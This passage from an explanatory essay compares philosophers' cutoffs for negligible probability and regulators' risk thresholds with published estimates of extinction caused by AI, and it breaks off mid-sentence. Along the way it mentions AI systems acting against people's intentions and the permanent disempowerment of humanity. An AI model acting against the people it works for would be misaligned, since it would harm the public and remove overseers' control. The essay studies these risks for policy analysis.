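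But this comparison leaves out how many people would die. A Parisian who accepts the risk of traffic risks only her own life. Treating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as equally trivial means counting 8.3 billion deaths as no worse than one. If a risk were negligible only when it caused no more expected deaths than the Parisian's, which is a millionth of a death, extinction would have to be less likely than about one in 8 quadrillion. That is slightly below Borel's terrestrial level.

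The terrestrial scale is the better fit for anyone deciding on behalf of humanity, because Borel derived it from the number of people in the world, and extinction would affect all of them. Someone who cares only about her own survival could use the human scale.

### Small chances and many people

Derek Parfit argued more generally in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but that it is a mistake to do so when the chance may affect very many people or when people will take it very many times.

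An act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person causes a millionth of an expected death. If it has the same chance of killing a million people, it causes one expected death, as many as an act that is certain to kill one person. If a million people each do something that has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, the chance of at least one death is about 63%, though each of them could say that her own act was harmless.

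Kosonen describes a man in a crowd who fires a gun into the air to celebrate. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible. If each of them discounts that chance to zero, the shot is better for every one of them. But the bullet will probably hit someone, and a moment's excitement does not make up for the injury. To avoid approving of the shot, a discounter has to give up the attractive principle that whatever is better for each person is better overall.

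Small extinction risks also add up over time. A civilisation that ignored a one-in-10,000 annual risk of extinction because it was below Buffon's cutoff would have about a 9.5% chance of dying out within a thousand years.

Parfit's warning is compatible with ignoring probabilities below a very low cutoff. He objects to applying the cutoff to each person or occasion separately when one decision covers many. Someone who uses a cutoff can answer much of this objection by adding up the chances before judging whether the total is negligible.

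### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers pose a stronger challenge by arguing that no cutoff is acceptable. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person with one year to live. The devil offers to exchange that year for a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, and she accepts. He keeps offering trades, each giving her ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous chance. After 50,000 trades, she has about one chance in 5 × 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and she almost certainly dies at once.

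The series of trades looks disastrous as a whole, even though each trade looked like an improvement. One response is to accept the final gamble, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Another is timidity, refusing one of the trades even though it offers a vastly larger payoff at only a slightly lower probability. The remaining option is to deny that a series of improvements always ends with something better than it began with.

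Discounters are timid in this sense. With Buffon's cutoff, a person would accept 9,205 trades and then refuse the next one, on identical terms, because it would take her chance just below one in 10,000. She would turn down a life ten times as long to avoid losing a thousandth of her chance. With Monton's cutoff, she would refuse after about 35,000 trades. Beckstead and Thomas also point out that no cutoff excludes all the objectionable gambles and nothing else. With Monton's, she would still give up any certain good for a chance slightly above one in two quadrillion if the prize were large enough. A vague cutoff would make the change less abrupt, but she would still have to stop accepting trades at some point.

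Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 with an argument very similar to one that Kosonen sets out. It starts with a choice between a safe option that is certain to create one happy life and a risky option that has a 40% chance of creating three happy lives and otherwise creates none. In a distant galaxy that the choice cannot affect, either zero, one or two happy lives will come into existence, depending on chance.

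| Happy lives created | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe option plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risky option plus galaxy | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the galaxy included, both options give a 30% chance of two lives. The risky option gives a 40% chance of three lives and a 30% chance of one, compared with 30% and 40% for the safe option, so the risky option is better overall. If events in a distant galaxy should make no difference to a choice here, the risky option must also be better without the galaxy.

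The argument works for any probability, however small, not just 40%. With a suitable range of outcomes in the distant galaxy, it shows that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 happy lives is better than one happy life for certain. To avoid fanaticism, a person must either reject the option with better overall odds or let distant, unrelated events affect what she should do.

The second of these is less strange than it sounds, because the principle that distant events never matter has its own problem. Jeffrey Russell compared two coin games that pay in happy lives, one here and one far away, with two games that each pay one life less. According to the principle, the first pair must be better. But Russell showed how to link the coin tosses so that both pairs always produce the same total. Someone who opposes fanaticism can therefore say that the principle was already doubtful. Its defenders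 could restrict it to gambles with finitely many outcomes, like the one in the table, but Russell sees no good reason why it should hold for those and fail for others.

### What discounting costs

Apart from the debate over fanaticism, discounters have had difficulty stating their own rule. Under the simplest version, a free ticket with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of £1 million is worth exactly as much as no ticket. This violates the principle of dominance, which says that an option is better if it might turn out better and cannot turn out worse. Lundgren and Stefánsson raised this problem in their 2020 criticism of treating risks as *de minimis*, or negligible.

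Kosonen shows that using the ignored outcomes to break ties does not fix the problem either. In an example with a 3% cutoff, gamble A gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. Gamble B is the same except that, in one case with a 1% chance, it pays $100 instead of $10, so B is plainly better. The rule removes the $100 prizes from both gambles and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. That makes A worth $5.05 and B worth $5.00, so there is no tie to break and the rule ranks A above B.

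Another version ignores improbable states of the world, meaning the circumstances that determine each option's outcome. It can produce circular preferences. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 and the rule ignores chances below 2%.

- Option A pays $1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Option B always pays $10.
- Option C pays $1,000 on the number 1, and otherwise $1.

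Option A beats B because A's 2% chance counts, which makes A worth $20. B beats C because C's 1% chance of $1,000 is ignored, which leaves C worth $1. But C also beats A. They pay the same on the number 1, the number 2 is too improbable to count, and on every other number C pays $1 while A pays nothing. Someone with these preferences has no best option when all three are available.

The version that Kosonen calls tail discounting ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores both extremes. It respects dominance, but a trader can exploit someone who follows it. Suppose the cutoff is one in 10,000 and a woman owns a ticket with a one-in-5,000 chance of an enormous prize, which she values highly. If the ticket counts only when a die lands on six, her chance falls to one in 30,000 and she considers the ticket almost worthless. If the die then lands on six, her chance returns to one in 5,000 and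 she values the ticket highly again. A trader can combine such gambles into a series of exchanges in which she pays for something she could have kept for free.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent.

These objections apply to low cutoffs as well as high ones, though a low cutoff causes problems in fewer real decisions. They support taking small chances of extinction into account, since the usual response to them is to ignore fewer small probabilities. But someone who abandons cutoffs without otherwise limiting value must again be willing to pay any price to play the coin game. Kosonen concludes that every way of handling tiny probabilities of vast value requires giving up a principle of rationality that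 seems compelling.

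## What levels of risk do regulators treat as too small to matter?

Philosophers haven't agreed on a cutoff for negligible risk, but regulators still have to decide which factories may open and which aircraft may fly, and many have published the numbers they use. Most of these numbers are either the largest risk a regulator will permit or the level below which it rarely asks for improvements. Almost none of them is a level below which people may ignore a risk altogether when making decisions.

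### Risks to one person

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, divides risks into three bands. It defined them in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major chemical hazards. The numbers attached to the bands measure individual risk, which is the chance that a hazard will kill a particular person within a year.

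HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit for the annual risk of death at one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of society. HSE considers risks above these limits unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It calls risks below one in a million a year "broadly acceptable" for workers and the public alike. Risks in between are tolerable if those responsible assess them properly, review them and keep them as low as is reasonably practicable.

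Employers must take any reasonably practicable precaution even against risks that HSE calls "broadly acceptable", so these risks are not negligible in the strict sense. HSE does, however, compare them to risks that people regard as trivial in daily life.

In the late 1990s, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Britain each year, a risk below HSE's lower boundary. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in greater danger. It dismisses a hazard as insignificant only if the risk is extremely low compared with the other risks people face and the hazard raises no wider concern in society. A threat of extinction could hardly avoid raising such concern.

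Even dangerous industries can have death rates far below the upper limit for workers of one in 1,000. In 1999–2000, about one in 13,000 people in farming and forestry and one in 21,000 in construction were killed at work. HSE says its limits "rarely bite" and calls all these numbers guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency decides how thoroughly to clean up a polluted site, it generally accepts an added lifetime cancer risk of between one in 10,000 and one in a million for an exposed person. It starts from one in a million but may accept a higher risk for practical reasons such as cost. Spread over 70 years, one in a million is about one in 70 million a year, which is much lower than HSE's lower boundary and probably the closest of these standards to a negligible level. However, The Open University explains that a one-in-a-million estimate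 of this kind is an upper bound, and the true risk is probably lower and may be zero.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was about one in 2,000 a year when the Commission set the goal, so the goal allowed an added risk of about one in 2 million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American regulators use such levels to work out which safety measures are adequate. The goals describe how safe a plant should be, but an operator that meets them must still take precautions.

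The smallest number comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration wants the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures in the aircraft's systems and assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind:

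1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The target of one in a billion per hour therefore applies to each type of failure, and the total for all 100 types is one in ten million per hour. An aircraft that flew all year without landing would have about a one-in-1,100 chance of such a failure, which makes the standard look much less strict than "one in a billion" suggests. The FAA calls failures at the target level "extremely improbable" and does not expect one during the working life of an aircraft type. But the manufacturer can't ignore these failures, because it has to show that its design meets the target.

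| Standard | As stated | Approximate yearly risk | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 | Limit of tolerable risk |
| HSE, public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | Limit of tolerable risk |
| HSE, lower boundary | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million | Insignificant, but reduced where practicable |
| US clean-up, upper end | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 700,000 | Highest risk generally accepted |
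| US clean-up, lower end | 1 in a million per lifetime | 1 in 70 million | Starting point for clean-up targets |
| US nuclear safety goal | 0.1% of other accident risk | 1 in 2 million | Goal for plant safety |
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Depends on hours flown | Design requirement for each type of failure |

Many countries' rules use the figure of one in a million a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Others looked at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, or weighed costs against benefits. None of these methods shows that a one-in-a-million risk to everyone at once is too small to matter.

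### Accidents that kill many people

Individual risk doesn't depend on how many people a hazard threatens or whether they would die together. If each of a million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, that could mean about one death a year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that kills them all.

Regulators set separate limits on societal risk, the chance that a single event will kill many people. They usually use a frequency–fatality curve, or FN curve, which plots how often accidents kill at least N people against N. A chemical plant might average one accident that kills at least one person every hundred years, one that kills at least ten every ten thousand years and one that kills at least a hundred every million years. The regulator draws a line on the same graph, and the risk is intolerable wherever the plant's curve rises above it. Risktec's *Societal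 risk criteria*, a guide by a safety consultancy, describes a common version with a second, lower line below which the risk is broadly acceptable.

The line slopes downwards because a larger accident does more harm. If regulators allow an accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years, they can allow one that kills a hundred only once in ten thousand years to keep the expected deaths the same. Regulators who think a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths can draw a steeper line. They will then sometimes reject one of two designs with equal expected deaths because its accidents would be larger.

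HSE's criterion is a single point on the graph. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its expected frequency is more than one in 5,000 years. It based this criterion on a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived near several large oil and gas installations. After improvements and debates in Parliament, ministers judged the risk there just tolerable. HSE later estimated the risks at about 1,400 hazardous sites and found that about 50 exceeded the criterion.

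Engineers commonly extend HSE's point to other death tolls by drawing a line on which ten times as many deaths require a tenth of the frequency. For hazardous sites, the Netherlands long used as a guide value a steeper line that required a hundredth of the frequency for ten times as many deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | British criterion, extended | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
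| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years |

Extended to the death of all 8.3 billion people alive, the British line would allow extinction once in 830 billion years and the Dutch line once in about 7 × 10²² years. Neither country has adopted such a rule. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even dam failures or stadium crushes. Still, the extension shows how far calling a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction tolerable would depart from existing policy on large accidents.

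HSE also believes that society finds some hazards unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". It does not name any, but extinction is an obvious candidate.

### Limits for the end of humanity

The earliest limit on a risk to everyone is one the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly used during the Second World War. Before the first atomic test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. In a 1959 magazine interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. He said the calculations put the chance slightly below that.

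There is good reason to doubt this story. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that the Los Alamos analysis contained no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to calculate one. The analysis gave physical reasons why the reaction could not spread, but allowed for a "distant probability" that the process was more complicated than assumed. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

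Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure of three in a million, since he never corrected an account that made him look reckless. If so, the figure shows what risk one senior scientist would have accepted during a world war, rather than what risk he would have ignored. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

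The story has become a model for AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, has urged AI companies to make a similar calculation before releasing very powerful systems, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. If Bethe was right, however, the Los Alamos scientists relied on an understanding of the physics that nobody could express as a probability. Researchers have no comparable theory of what an advanced AI would do.

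### The collider reviews

The question came up again around 2000 in the safety reviews of the RHIC collider in New York State. Some people worried that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would turn everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the earth. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against this convincing. Two groups, one led by Busza and the other by Dar, also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory alone.

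They reasoned that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years. If such collisions could start the process, the moon would probably no longer exist and astronomers would see more stars exploding. From the moon's survival, Busza's group calculated upper limits on the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in 50 billion depending on the assumptions. Dar's group used the rate of stellar explosions to put that chance below one in 50 million. Kent stresses that these upper limits are consistent with a true risk of zero.

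Kent objected to how the physicists described the limits. Dar's group concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, so a limit of one in 50 million for each run would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the earth at some point. In the first version of its paper, Busza's group thought even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticisms, the group removed the reassuring language and declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

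Kent then proposed his own limits. He argued that nobody would call the risk negligible if an experiment were certain to kill one person. With six billion people alive, a one-in-six-billion chance of killing everyone also amounts to one expected death, and is at least as bad for anyone who is averse to large losses. A risk of extinction is therefore negligible only if it is far below one in six billion. The one-in-50-million limit was much too weak by this standard because it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rújula, a member of Dar's group who also led a review at the European physics laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

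De Rújula's reply would be reasonable if he ignored all probabilities below one in a million, but he would have to defend that cutoff. Nobody thinks it absurd to multiply a small risk by the number of people exposed when estimating deaths from a pollutant.

Kent based an acceptable level of risk on British nuclear waste policy, which required operators to keep reducing some risks until they were below one in a million a year, even for events that would typically kill only about five people. For an event that would kill six billion people, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent also estimated that about 10¹⁷ people would live over the next billion years if humanity survived at its present size. Counting their lives lowers the limit to one in 10²² a year.

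Kent considered the objection that his argument ignored the benefits of the experiment. He accepted that benefits might justify a risk above his limits, but pointed out that they could never make it negligible. He also considered the objection that a small new risk hardly matters beside existing ones, such as the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid, whose probability scientists put at about one in 100 million a year.

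In practice, it may also be impossible to show that a risk is below one in 10¹⁵. The argument by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg implies that a safety review with even a small chance of a serious error can rarely support such a low figure. Kent thought that further theoretical work and careful preliminary experiments could have lowered RHIC's limit considerably. He also wanted the public and independent experts to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, so that scientists could not choose one to suit their results.

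### Russell's limit for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a numerical limit for extinction risk from AI, based on nuclear safety. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he suggests that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a summary of a question session, gives his limit as one in 100 million a year. In Koch's account, *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell starts from one in a million for a meltdown but reaches the same limit for extinction, which he compares to the risk from an asteroid.

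Russell's figures for how far AI exceeds this limit range from 100,000 times to as much as 50 million times. *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (Mint, 2026) reports the highest figure, which he gave at the summit. Part of the variation comes from the estimate he starts with. A 10% chance of extinction is ten million times one in 100 million, but the 10% covers many years, while the limit is annual. Spread evenly over ten years, the same 10% would be about a million times the limit.

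Russell's limit is lenient compared with other safety rules, though it may seem impossibly strict. A one-in-100-million chance each year that everyone dies comes to 83 expected deaths a year, whereas an accident at HSE's limit, 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, comes to 0.01 a year. Extinction is far more than ten or a hundred times worse than a typical meltdown, so Russell would have to ask for a much lower probability to treat the two consistently.

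| Limit | Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths among 8.3 billion people | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million, once | 25,000 | Acceptable in wartime |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million a year | 83 a year | Acceptable |
| Kent, one expected death | 1 in 6 billion, once | 1.4 | Too large to be negligible |
| British criterion, extended | 1 in 830 billion a year | 0.01 a year | Limit of tolerable risk |
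| Kent, from nuclear waste policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year | Upper bound on acceptable risk |
| Kent, with future lives | 1 in 10²² a year | Less than a trillionth a year | Upper bound on acceptable risk |

Russell wants developers to prove that they meet the limit before they release a system, as aircraft makers and drug companies must. He told NDTV in September 2026 (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*) that this requirement would be "a barrier across the track", which a company could cross only after demonstrating safety. Companies have objected that they don't know how to comply with any numerical limit on risk. Russell answers that regulators would not accept this excuse from the builder of a nuclear power station. His answer is persuasive if nobody needs to build the system, but less so if a delay would have serious downsides, because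 a standard that no developer can show it meets amounts to a ban.

### What AI governance has adopted

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined whether AI companies should set limits on risk as other industries do. They distinguished risk thresholds, which limit how likely and severe a harm may be, from capability thresholds, which describe what an AI system can do. For example, a company could set a risk threshold that a system must not raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points, or a capability threshold that it must not be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

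Risk thresholds concern the harm itself, so they let a company compare different dangers on one scale. Choosing a threshold in advance also prevents a company from deciding after a test that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But applying a threshold requires estimating the risk, which Koessler and colleagues think nobody can yet do reliably for advanced AI. A strict limit might also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. An estimate above the risk threshold might oblige the company to inform its board or run more tests without automatically stopping the release.

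A company that wanted to set a threshold for extinction risk would also have to decide whose risk to count. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the amount that AI adds. But if several companies are building similar systems, and each measures only what its own system adds to the danger from its competitors, all of them may stay within their limits while the total risk keeps rising.

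Governments have so far asked AI companies to set thresholds for risk without choosing the numbers themselves. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the levels at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they could do so in terms of capabilities, estimates of risk or safeguards. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to explain how they decide whether a serious risk is acceptable, including the risk of losing control of a system. They normally do this by defining measurable tiers of capability, and may add estimates of risk. The code lets companies choose the level of risk they accept and sets no maximum probability of extinction.

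The companies' own frameworks are similar. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, matched particular capabilities with safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also described dangerous capabilities that call for extra precautions. None of the three appears to have published a numerical limit on the chance of extinction. A company that releases a system below its capability threshold still accepts some risk, but neither it nor the public knows how much.

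### How much risk would growth be worth?

Economists have asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for the wealth AI might create. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, showed in 2024 that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Under one common assumption, the gains from AI could justify about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, people should accept much less risk, because "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable", as *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes him. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, since extra years don't lose value in the same way.

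In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate the answer for their benevolent planner. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it grows by perhaps 30% a year, but there is a probability p that everyone dies at once. The planner measures the value of consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where a higher θ means that extra consumption loses value faster. At θ = 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. The planner adds up this value over all future years, giving less weight to later ones. If the total is W₀ without AI and W₁ with safe AI, the gamble is worthwhile as long as (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

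p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

If the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, this comes to about 45% for θ = 1, 0.28% for θ = 1.5 and 0.001% for θ = 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table has 0.0028, or 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most studies of how people behave.

The low figures also depend on how far present consumption is assumed to be above subsistence. In the model, life has no value when consumption, C, is 1, which represents bare subsistence. The published results correspond to a present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. When θ is 2, value can never rise above 1, and at 47,000 times subsistence it is at 99.998% of this ceiling. Growth can then add almost nothing, so the planner accepts almost no risk. If people today consumed only 100 times the subsistence level, the same formula would give much higher figures.

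| θ | Acceptable risk, consumption 47,000 times subsistence | Acceptable risk, consumption 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.54% |

Discounting also has a large effect. With θ = 1.5 and the original level of consumption, the planner would also accept certain human extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date has only 0.28% of the weight it would have today. Someone who thinks that people born in two centuries matter as much as people alive now would reject these terms, and with no discounting the planner would never accept them.

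The models' answers range from one in 87,000 to nearly two in three, so a government can't use them to decide how much risk to accept. The models also don't identify a negligible risk. Growiec and Prettner find that even a planner who would go ahead with AI despite high odds of extinction would pay a great deal to reduce those odds.

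## Which published estimates fall below which thresholds?

The superforecasters' median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 works out to a risk of about one in 20,000 a year. That is roughly fifty times the level at which HSE treats a risk to one person as insignificant, but half the level it considers intolerable for the public. Their median for 2030 is far lower and falls below several thresholds. No estimate from a named person or group falls below the British limit on large accidents when that limit is extended to the death of everyone, though extending it that far involves a lot of guesswork.

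### Converting the estimates

The tournament ended in October 2022, so its forecasts for 2100 cover about 78 years and those for 2030 about eight. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, the formula for a constant yearly risk gives

r = 1 − (1 − 0.0038)^(1/78) ≈ 0.000049,

or about one in 20,000. Dividing this by HSE's lower boundary of one in a million gives 49.

The last four columns of the table give each estimate divided by a threshold in this way. A number below 1 means the estimate is below the threshold. Buffon's cutoff applies to the whole probability of an outcome, so its column uses the stated chance without converting it.

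| Estimate | Stated chance | Yearly risk | HSE limit for the public (1 in 10,000 a year) | HSE lower boundary (1 in a million a year) | Buffon's cutoff (1 in 10,000 in total) | British large-accident line, extended (1 in 830 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1 in 100 | Over 100 | Over 10,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 8 billion |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% in 78 years | 1 in 350 | 29 | 2,900 | 2,000 | 2.4 billion |
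| Tournament's AI experts, to 2100 | 3% in 78 years | 1 in 2,600 | 3.9 | 390 | 300 | 320 million |
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 0.38% in 78 years | 1 in 20,000 | 0.49 | 49 | 38 | 40 million |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% in 78 years | 1 in 65,000 | 0.15 | 15 | 12 | 13 million |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, to 2100 | 0.088% in 78 years | 1 in 89,000 | 0.11 | 11 | 8.8 | 9 million |
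| Superforecasters, to 2030 | 0.0001% in 8 years | 1 in 8 million | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| Fodor | 0.0005% in 100 years | 1 in 20 million | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 42,000 |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% in 50 years | 1 in 250 million | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 3,300 |
| Lowest positive answer in the tournament | 1 in 100 billion in 78 years | 1 in 8 trillion | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 | 0.11 |

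Hubinger's figure is a minimum, since he wrote "more than 10%" in the post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The two groups from 2023 estimated the chance of either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Fodor and Thorstad estimated existential catastrophe, which is broader still, so each one's estimate for extinction alone can be no higher than the figure in the table. But both considered only AI systems that act against people's intentions, so neither figure covers deliberate misuse.

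Several well-known estimates can't go in the table because they have no end date. These include Geoffrey Irving's about 50%, Neel Nanda's 10% and Yann LeCun's "under 0.01%". If LeCun meant the next ten years, his upper limit is one in 100,000 a year, ten times HSE's lower boundary. If he meant the next thousand years, it is one in ten million a year, a tenth of that boundary.

Other estimates cover too many outcomes besides extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on methods for supervising very capable AI systems, as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. He gave no probability, and it's unclear which outcomes he would count as similarly bad. The 25% from the Summit on Existential Security and Carlsmith's 5%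 are both for outcomes by a given date, but they include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

The AI Impacts question with a 100-year limit also covers both extinction and disempowerment. Its median answer in 2023 was 5%, or about one in 2,000 a year. For extinction alone to be below one in a million a year, it would have to make up less than one five-hundredth of that answer, and nobody has measured its share. Because the estimate also includes disempowerment, a tiny number could show that extinction is improbable, but a high number can't show that it is likely.

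### Limits on the risk to one person

Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly chance is directly comparable with HSE's limits for one person's yearly risk of death. As a yearly chance, the superforecasters' median estimate to 2100 falls between HSE's two limits, in the band it calls tolerable. The estimates from the 2023 sceptics and the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores fall in the same band. Under HSE's rules, whoever creates a risk in that band would still have to reduce it.

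The estimates from the tournament's AI experts and from the concerned group are above the upper limit for the public. Hubinger's figure is more than a hundred times that limit and about ten times the limit for workers, which HSE sets higher because workers accept some danger as part of their job.

Only the superforecasters' median for 2030 and the estimates by Fodor, Thorstad and the most sceptical tournament participants are under the lower boundary, below which HSE calls a risk "broadly acceptable".

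Hadshar also gives the same superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons (0.074%) and from natural causes such as asteroids (0.0043%). Spread over 78 years, these come to about one in 105,000 and one in 1.8 million a year. The natural risk is therefore below HSE's lower boundary, but the superforecasters' estimate for AI is almost ninety times as high. These forecasts therefore don't support calling the risk from AI acceptable on the grounds that people accept the risk from asteroids.

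The sceptics in the 2023 project didn't call their own estimates negligible either. Hadshar and her co-authors quote one who described the overall risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes" and another who said his side regarded 1% as a high risk. These are individual remarks, but Hadshar and her co-authors report that many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high.

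These limits are hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what counts as one source of risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that Britain's nuclear regulator applies the levels of one in 10,000 and one in a million to each plant, whereas the extinction estimates cover every AI system in the world. If ten companies contributed equally to the superforecasters' one in 20,000, each would account for about one in 200,000 a year. That is still five times the lower limit, so each company's share would be broadly acceptable only if there were about fifty or more companies.

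A company could report a smaller number by measuring only the risk it adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many AI organisations now rely on this "marginal risk" but measure it from different starting points, such as human performance. Two companies could therefore report different marginal risks for equally dangerous systems, and neither number would measure how likely extinction is overall.

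### Philosophers' cutoffs

The superforecasters' median for 2030, one in a million, is a hundredth of Buffon's cutoff. Someone who accepts his cutoff could ignore AI-caused extinction in any decision whose effects end by 2030. Fodor's and Thorstad's estimates are also below the cutoff. The 2100 medians exceed it, and even the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a figure almost nine times the cutoff.

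Borel's cutoff for treating a probability as negligible in human affairs is one in a million. Thorstad's estimate, one in five million, falls below it. The superforecasters' median for 2030 equals the cutoff, and Fodor's estimate is above it at five in a million.

Applying Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000 to short periods can give a different answer. At one in 20,000 a year, the risk over any two years is just below the cutoff. Someone who planned two years at a time and ignored everything below the cutoff would ignore extinction in every period until 2100, although by her own figures the total chance was 38 times the cutoff. Parfit warned about this error, and to avoid it the table compares the cutoff with the total probability.

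Monton's cutoff, about one in two quadrillion, excludes only seven of the tournament's 163 answers, all of them zero. The cutoff makes no difference to those seven participants, because their expected loss from AI-caused extinction is already zero. The lowest positive answer was 20,000 times higher than the cutoff.

The superforecasters' median estimate for the century is one in 263, so calling the risk negligible on that estimate requires a cutoff above that. No philosopher or mathematician has proposed a cutoff that high. It would also mean ignoring the danger of a disease that kills one patient in 300.

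### Extending the limits on large accidents

HSE's criterion for large accidents also accounts for the number of deaths, and the result is much less favourable to AI. No regulator endorses extending such a criterion to extinction, so this comparison only illustrates what would follow from applying the same reasoning to 8.3 billion deaths.

The British line starts from HSE's limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years and lowers the permitted frequency in proportion to the deaths. The world's population is 166 million times larger than 50, so extinction could happen at most once in

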